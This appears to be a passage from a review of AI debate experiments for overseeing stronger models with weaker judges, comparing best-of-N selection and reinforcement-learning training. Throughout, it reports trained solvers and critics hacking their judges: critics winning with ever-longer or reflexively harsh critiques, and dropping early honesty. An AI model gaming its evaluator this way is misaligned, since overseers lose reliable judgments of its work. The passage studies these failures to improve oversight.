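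| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Change in macro-F1, debate against consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points; +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 points, not significant |
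| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 points, not significant |

In the three pairings that improved, judges approved wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected about as many correct ones as before. A developer who used the verdicts as rewards would therefore reward fewer wrong solutions.

Elasky and colleagues give two conditions for debate to help. The first is that the critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than a judge that sees only the solution. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic was no better at this than the judge. The critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, so that advantage alone is not enough.

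The second condition is that the judge checks what the critic says. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts and recorded whether the judge had done its own working. In debates that ended in the right verdict, the judges in the three successful pairings had done so at least 91% of the time. When gpt-oss-20B was the judge, the rate was 67–82% without a critic and 16–31% with one. With a critic, it tended to summarise the disagreement instead of settling it.

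Five pairings are too few to separate these conditions. Both held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, and the successful pairings were also the most capable. An update casts some doubt on the second condition. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, report that Qwen3.5-35B's recall as a judge was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop must come from the questions, since those the critic gets wrong are likely to be harder. But Elasky and colleagues think judges were probably often accepting the critic's verdict without checking it. The high rates of checking don't rule this out, because they cover only verdicts that turned out right.

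The judge did as well after seeing only the solution and the critic's first response as it did after a full debate, so the rebuttals added nothing measurable. One commenter on the update objected that the setup "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", since the critic is free to agree and nobody is trying to deceive the judge. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debates are not adversarial. The commenter also suspected that macro-F1 overstated the benefit of debate, because it gives higher scores to judges who approve and reject in more equal numbers. Elasky and colleagues replied that plain accuracy rose by 8 to 11 points in the three successful pairings.

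The update also adds three pairings on competition maths, and debate beat consultancy in two of them. One was gpt-oss, which had gained nothing on code. Its judge reached a macro-F1 of 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw the solution with no argument. Debate appeared to help only because the proposer's speeches in consultancy had made the judge worse. Against the stricter no-argument baseline, debate still helps in four of the eight pairings.

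### People and models judging unfamiliar facts

In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues, the group that had studied debaters' beliefs, compared human and model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments such as mirror life and exascale computing. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements over three rounds, and judges chose a statement before and after the debate. The study included 507 people in five conditions, and each person saw a debate or consultancy on only one topic. About half began with a false belief about the general topic.

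People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028). In the consultancy group, accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.25% to 48.75%. However, the debate group had started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its rise may have been a return to chance. Another group read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. They scored 58.4%, which was not significantly better than guessing. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy, as it had for people judging QuALITY debates. Across the debate and deliberation groups, judges were right 61% of the time after the debate, but 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

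Model judges started from a much higher level, and debate moved them in both directions:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Claude Sonnet 4's decline is not significant at the 5% level. Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or false belief about each topic before judging, but to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. Under these instructions, debate significantly improved the accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not of the other proprietary models. These results may partly reflect how each model handled the conflicting instructions.

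Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between debater and judge is moderate. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to Claude Opus 4.5 to learn from it, and Gemma 3 4B may be too weak to follow it. This resembles Kenton and colleagues' results but fits the human judges badly, since Carro and colleagues assume that the gap was largest for humans.

Their other, simpler explanation is that the models had probably seen most of these facts in training, while the people had not, and that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The questions required specialist knowledge but little reasoning. The human judges were therefore in much the same position as a judge who can't read the story, except that they had no verified quotations.

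## Does best-of-N predict what happens when debaters are trained?

A developer who adopted debate would probably train models to win debates rather than sample sixteen drafts of every argument. When Khan and colleagues announced their best-of-N results on LessWrong, one commenter, who had expected a method that adjusted the debaters using the judge's gradient, wrote that a result limited to inference time "generalizes much less far than I expected". Valentine replied that best-of-N was "a reasonable approximation of moderate amounts of RL training", but agreed that training could optimize the debaters much more strongly.

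Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the model's weights after each batch of debates to make high-reward arguments more likely, then samples new arguments from the changed model. Over many steps it can reach arguments that the original model would almost never write, which best-of-N can't do. A habit that wins on one question also carries over to others. Valentine said he wouldn't be surprised if human debaters who knew they faced a model judge found strange strategies that broke the link between persuasiveness and accuracy. A heavily trained model might find them too.

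Best-of-N predicted some results of later experiments better than others. It correctly suggested that stronger debaters can help a judge who lacks information, and that a critic makes a weak judge harder to fool. But it gave little indication that a trained critic would also learn to fool the judge.

### Training on hidden stories

Radhakrishnan tried both methods at Anthropic in 2023, using best-of-N to test what RL might do with less compute. The debaters were versions of Claude 2 arguing about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. Each wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's. A debater's reward was the score the judge gave its answer minus the score for the other answer, so one debater's gain was the other's loss.

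Debaters' Elo ratings rose with both training and N, and the two gains added together. The strongest debater had 50 steps of RL and used best-of-16. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge by showing it the correct answers, and its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that had the same training but saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. These figures pool debaters of all strengths, so the improvement came from the judge. More persuasive debaters had no strong effect on accuracy, which Radhakrishnan thought was probably due to the limits of the models at the time.

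Arnesen, Rein and Michael did find an effect in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They trained copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, as debaters using a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO raises the probability of the better output in a pair relative to the worse one, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

Standard DPO uses only the information about which output is better. Arnesen and colleagues also used how much better it was. At each turn they sampled two speeches for the same side, played out the rest of the debate from both, and recorded the judge's average final confidence in that side. If these averages are r₀ and r₁, the model learns to prefer the first speech with probability:

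P = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₀ − r₁)))

Two speeches that receive confidences of 80% and 60% give a target of about 80%. If they receive 61% and 60%, the target is 52%, so the model learns little from a difference that may be noise.

The fully trained debater beat its starting version 82.5% of the time, and the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when it read the trained model's debates (p < 10⁻⁶). The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that Arnesen and colleagues had fine-tuned on earlier verdicts to make its confidence more realistic. It was not trained on the new debaters' transcripts, and the debaters' rewards did not depend on the correct answers. Best-of-N had also shown, on the same kind of question, that judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive.

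Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants and presented their arguments to the judge in three ways:

| What the judge read | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, arguing for one answer | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of debate's advantage therefore came from the judge seeing a case for both answers. Only debaters could respond to each other, but this added at most two points. One-round debates worked as well as two-round ones, and Khan and colleagues had also found little benefit from extra rounds.

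After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. Best-of-N debaters also used more quotations than plain ones. In the Anthropic experiment, the amount of quoted text stayed roughly constant. That may be why accuracy did not rise with Elo, although the models and training methods also differed.

An untrained GPT-4o judge ranked the debaters almost exactly as the training judge did (a correlation of 0.98), but its ranking of the consultants matched much less closely (0.51). Arnesen and colleagues suggest that the consultants had learned what convinced one particular judge. Training the consultants did not make that judge less accurate, whereas Khan and colleagues had found that accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by one of Arnesen's co-authors, attributes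 the fall in Khan's study to a judge that agreed with consultants about 90% of the time.

The talk also points out that these experiments improved the supervisor's accuracy, whereas the eventual aim is to make the trained model more accurate. Assigning debaters the answers they defend makes that impossible to measure, because they never choose an answer themselves.

### Selecting against a critic

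Arcadia Alignment designed a form of best-of-N in which a proposer writes a solution to an open-ended problem, a critic attacks it, and a weaker judge estimates whether it is correct. It measures proposer accuracy, the probability that the selected solution is right. That accuracy can rise even if the judge gets no better, as long as the judge gives correct solutions higher scores on average.

The selection is nested, with the critic's choice inside the proposer's:

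1. The proposer writes 50 solutions to a problem, and the critic writes 50 critiques of each.
2. The judge reads each solution with each of its critiques and answers yes or no to whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".
3. For each solution, a best-of-m rule favours the critiques that produce the lowest scores. The average score under this rule becomes the solution's value.
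4. A best-of-n rule favours the solutions with the highest values.
5. The experimenters calculate how likely the selected solution is to be correct.

Suppose that, without critiques, the judge scores an incorrect program 0.9 and a correct one 0.8, so selection favours the incorrect program. If a critic finds a bug that lowers the incorrect program's score to 0.3, while the most damaging critique of the correct program lowers its score only to 0.6, selection favours the correct program. Khan and colleagues' dummy reply could not have this effect because it contained no criticism.

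Once the judge has scored everything, the experimenters can vary n and m separately without running the models again. If the solutions have ranks from 1 (worst) to 50 (best), best-of-n chooses the one at rank r with probability:

(r/50)^n − ((r−1)/50)^n

For n = 1, every solution has a 2% chance. For n = 10, the top one has a chance of about 18%.

The full procedure includes a rebuttal round, which adds 20 replies to each critique, and it takes about 52,500 calls and costs about $500 per question with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater. Arcadia Alignment therefore used only 28 questions, drawn from programming problems (LiveCodeBench), visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) and formal proofs (miniF2F, in the proof-checking language Lean). It chose questions that the model solved at most 60% of the time. The main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, which had to answer in a single word without reasoning first.

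Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On the programming problems, accuracy fell as the judge's approval rose. This was judge hacking, in which selection favors wrong solutions that the judge mistakenly scores highly.

Adding a critic countered judge hacking on both the programming problems and the proofs, lowering the judge's approval and raising accuracy. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. To check whether the extra text alone explained the gains, Arcadia Alignment let the proposer do a matching amount of extra thinking. Debate still did better than extra thinking on the programming problems and puzzles, but worse on the proofs.

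Selecting the critic as well made almost no difference on average: a critic prompted to attack the solution did about as well with its first attempt as with one selected from ten. On five of the ten programming problems, selection found critiques that worked out a counterexample, and accuracy rose. On another problem, even the best critics could not find a counterexample, and stronger selection lowered accuracy.

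A follow-up comment on the post compared two ways to use extra critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal round. Much of the benefit therefore came from a less noisy estimate of each solution's quality. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from stronger critics, and Arcadia Alignment suspects they might matter more if the proposer were under heavier pressure.

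Arcadia Alignment considers success with best-of-N necessary but not sufficient for success with RL. It expects RL to move further along a similar curve of accuracy against win rate, so whether accuracy rises or falls with win rate should carry over better than the level of accuracy. The group bases this expectation on earlier work on training a single model against a reward model, and warns that it is less certain with two players.

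### Training the solver and the critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained one model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, both to solve competition maths problems and to criticise solutions. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdicts supply the reward. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the problems on its own and received no training.

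The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was its share of the votes, r, and the critic's was 1 − r. The experimenters used the correct answers only to measure results. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post named after the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they would keep only the solver's first answer after training. The critic's purpose is to make the reward more accurate, and it may argue against a correct solution as long as the solver learns to solve problems correctly.

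Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising, but its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. Adding a critic raised the peak to 74.7%, and accuracy stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers gave a peak of 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that they were overconfident about the two-point gain. They put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They pooled three runs without a critic and four with one. They consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, since a developer without an answer key wouldn't know to stop training at the peak.

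To track the judge's reliability, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP and FP be the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions that the judge approves, and TN and FN the numbers of incorrect and correct solutions that it rejects. Then:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

On the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and a judge approves all of them along with 25 of the 30 incorrect ones. Its accuracy is 75%, but its MCC is only 0.35, because it rejects so few of the incorrect solutions. Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily as training went on, but with one it stayed stable for much longer.

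These results depended on keeping critiques short. The critics could reason privately at any length, but lost reward if the critique that the judge read went over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, critics wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy collapsed in those runs. Khan and colleagues' model judges had also favoured length. However, a critic may need more space than the limit allows to explain a subtle mistake.

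Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, the solver did best with a critique and a rebuttal, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither. The rebuttal had not helped with the standard judge. With best-of-N, extra rounds had likewise protected a weak judge on two of Arcadia Alignment's three tasks.

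Wells and colleagues ran a smaller experiment at about the same time, with Qwen3-30B as solver and critic and Llama 3.1 8B as judge. On school competition problems, training with debate raised the solver's accuracy more than training without a critic, but less than training on the correct answers. But the judge became much less reliable. The critic learned to criticize solutions harshly whether or not they were wrong, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones.

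Accuracy can rise under such a judge because RL compares several attempts at the same problem. Even if the judge rejects most attempts, the solver learns to prefer correct solutions as long as the judge rejects them slightly less often than incorrect ones. It is unclear how long this would last, since the published comparison used a single random seed.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies partly to the problems each used. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the problems it was given, which Kenton and colleagues think is why Wells's team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. But as in Wells's study, Kenton's critics came to dominate the debates when they could write at length. Kenton and colleagues conclude that judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

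### What selection missed

The best-of-N experiments gave only a faint sign of this problem. In Arcadia Alignment's programming tests without a rebuttal, applying best-of-N to the critic had a noisy or slightly negative effect. Critics in these studies also have an advantage that Khan and colleagues' debaters lacked. If a trick works on the judge, a critic that always argues "incorrect" can use it on every solution, and it always pushes the verdict the same way. When two debaters defend opposite answers, both can use the trick, so its effects partly cancel.

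Training can also remove honesty that a model shows at the start. Elasky and colleagues' untrained critics were free to agree with a solution. Kenton and colleagues also instructed their critic, in their main prompt, to confirm correct solutions, and early in training the critic often conceded. By the end it rarely did, because it was rewarded only for votes against the solver. The benefit that Elasky and colleagues measured might therefore not last if developers trained those critics to win.

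The two kinds of experiment also gave different results on whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found that a prompted critic was enough. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, debate with a fixed critic did no better than having no critic, and they concluded that training the solver and critic together is essential. A likely explanation is that a solver under long training learns to get past a fixed critic, just as it learns to get past a fixed judge, while choosing among 50 existing solutions seldom finds one that does. Kenton and colleagues give no figures for these runs, so the disagreement is not settled.

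Results also differed on whether it helps to show a judge both sides at once. Doing so made the judge more accurate in Arnesen and colleagues' consultancy tests. But when Kenton and colleagues trained a solver by having the judge choose between two of its solutions, the solver hacked the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. The comparison is loose because the solver's two solutions did not have to give opposite answers.

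Judge hacking also seems to spread easily between questions, which best-of-N can't show because it selects separately for each one. When Kenton and colleagues trained the model on the correct answers, its reward was much higher on the training problems than on new ones. The gap was much smaller when they trained it on the judge's verdicts. They suggest this is because a judge makes similar errors on many problems, while mathematical skills are more specific.

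Training can also succeed where best-of-N would struggle, which casts doubt on the claim that training works only if best-of-N does. Kenton and colleagues instructed some solvers to give wrong answers. Accuracy started much lower, but RL, with or without a critic, brought peak accuracy close to its usual level despite the instruction. Best-of-N could have selected a correct answer only when the model still happened to write one.

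RL does not always find the behaviour that a protocol is meant to reward. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on a more elaborate form of debate that has theoretical guarantees. One player breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The players settled into strategies that were uninformative or that exploited the estimator's weaknesses. Because the model was so small, this failure is weak evidence about larger models.

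Of these experiments, only Anthropic's in 2023 applied both best-of-N and RL to the same debaters, and it compared their Elo ratings, not a solver's accuracy. Arcadia Alignment plans to check its method against full training runs.
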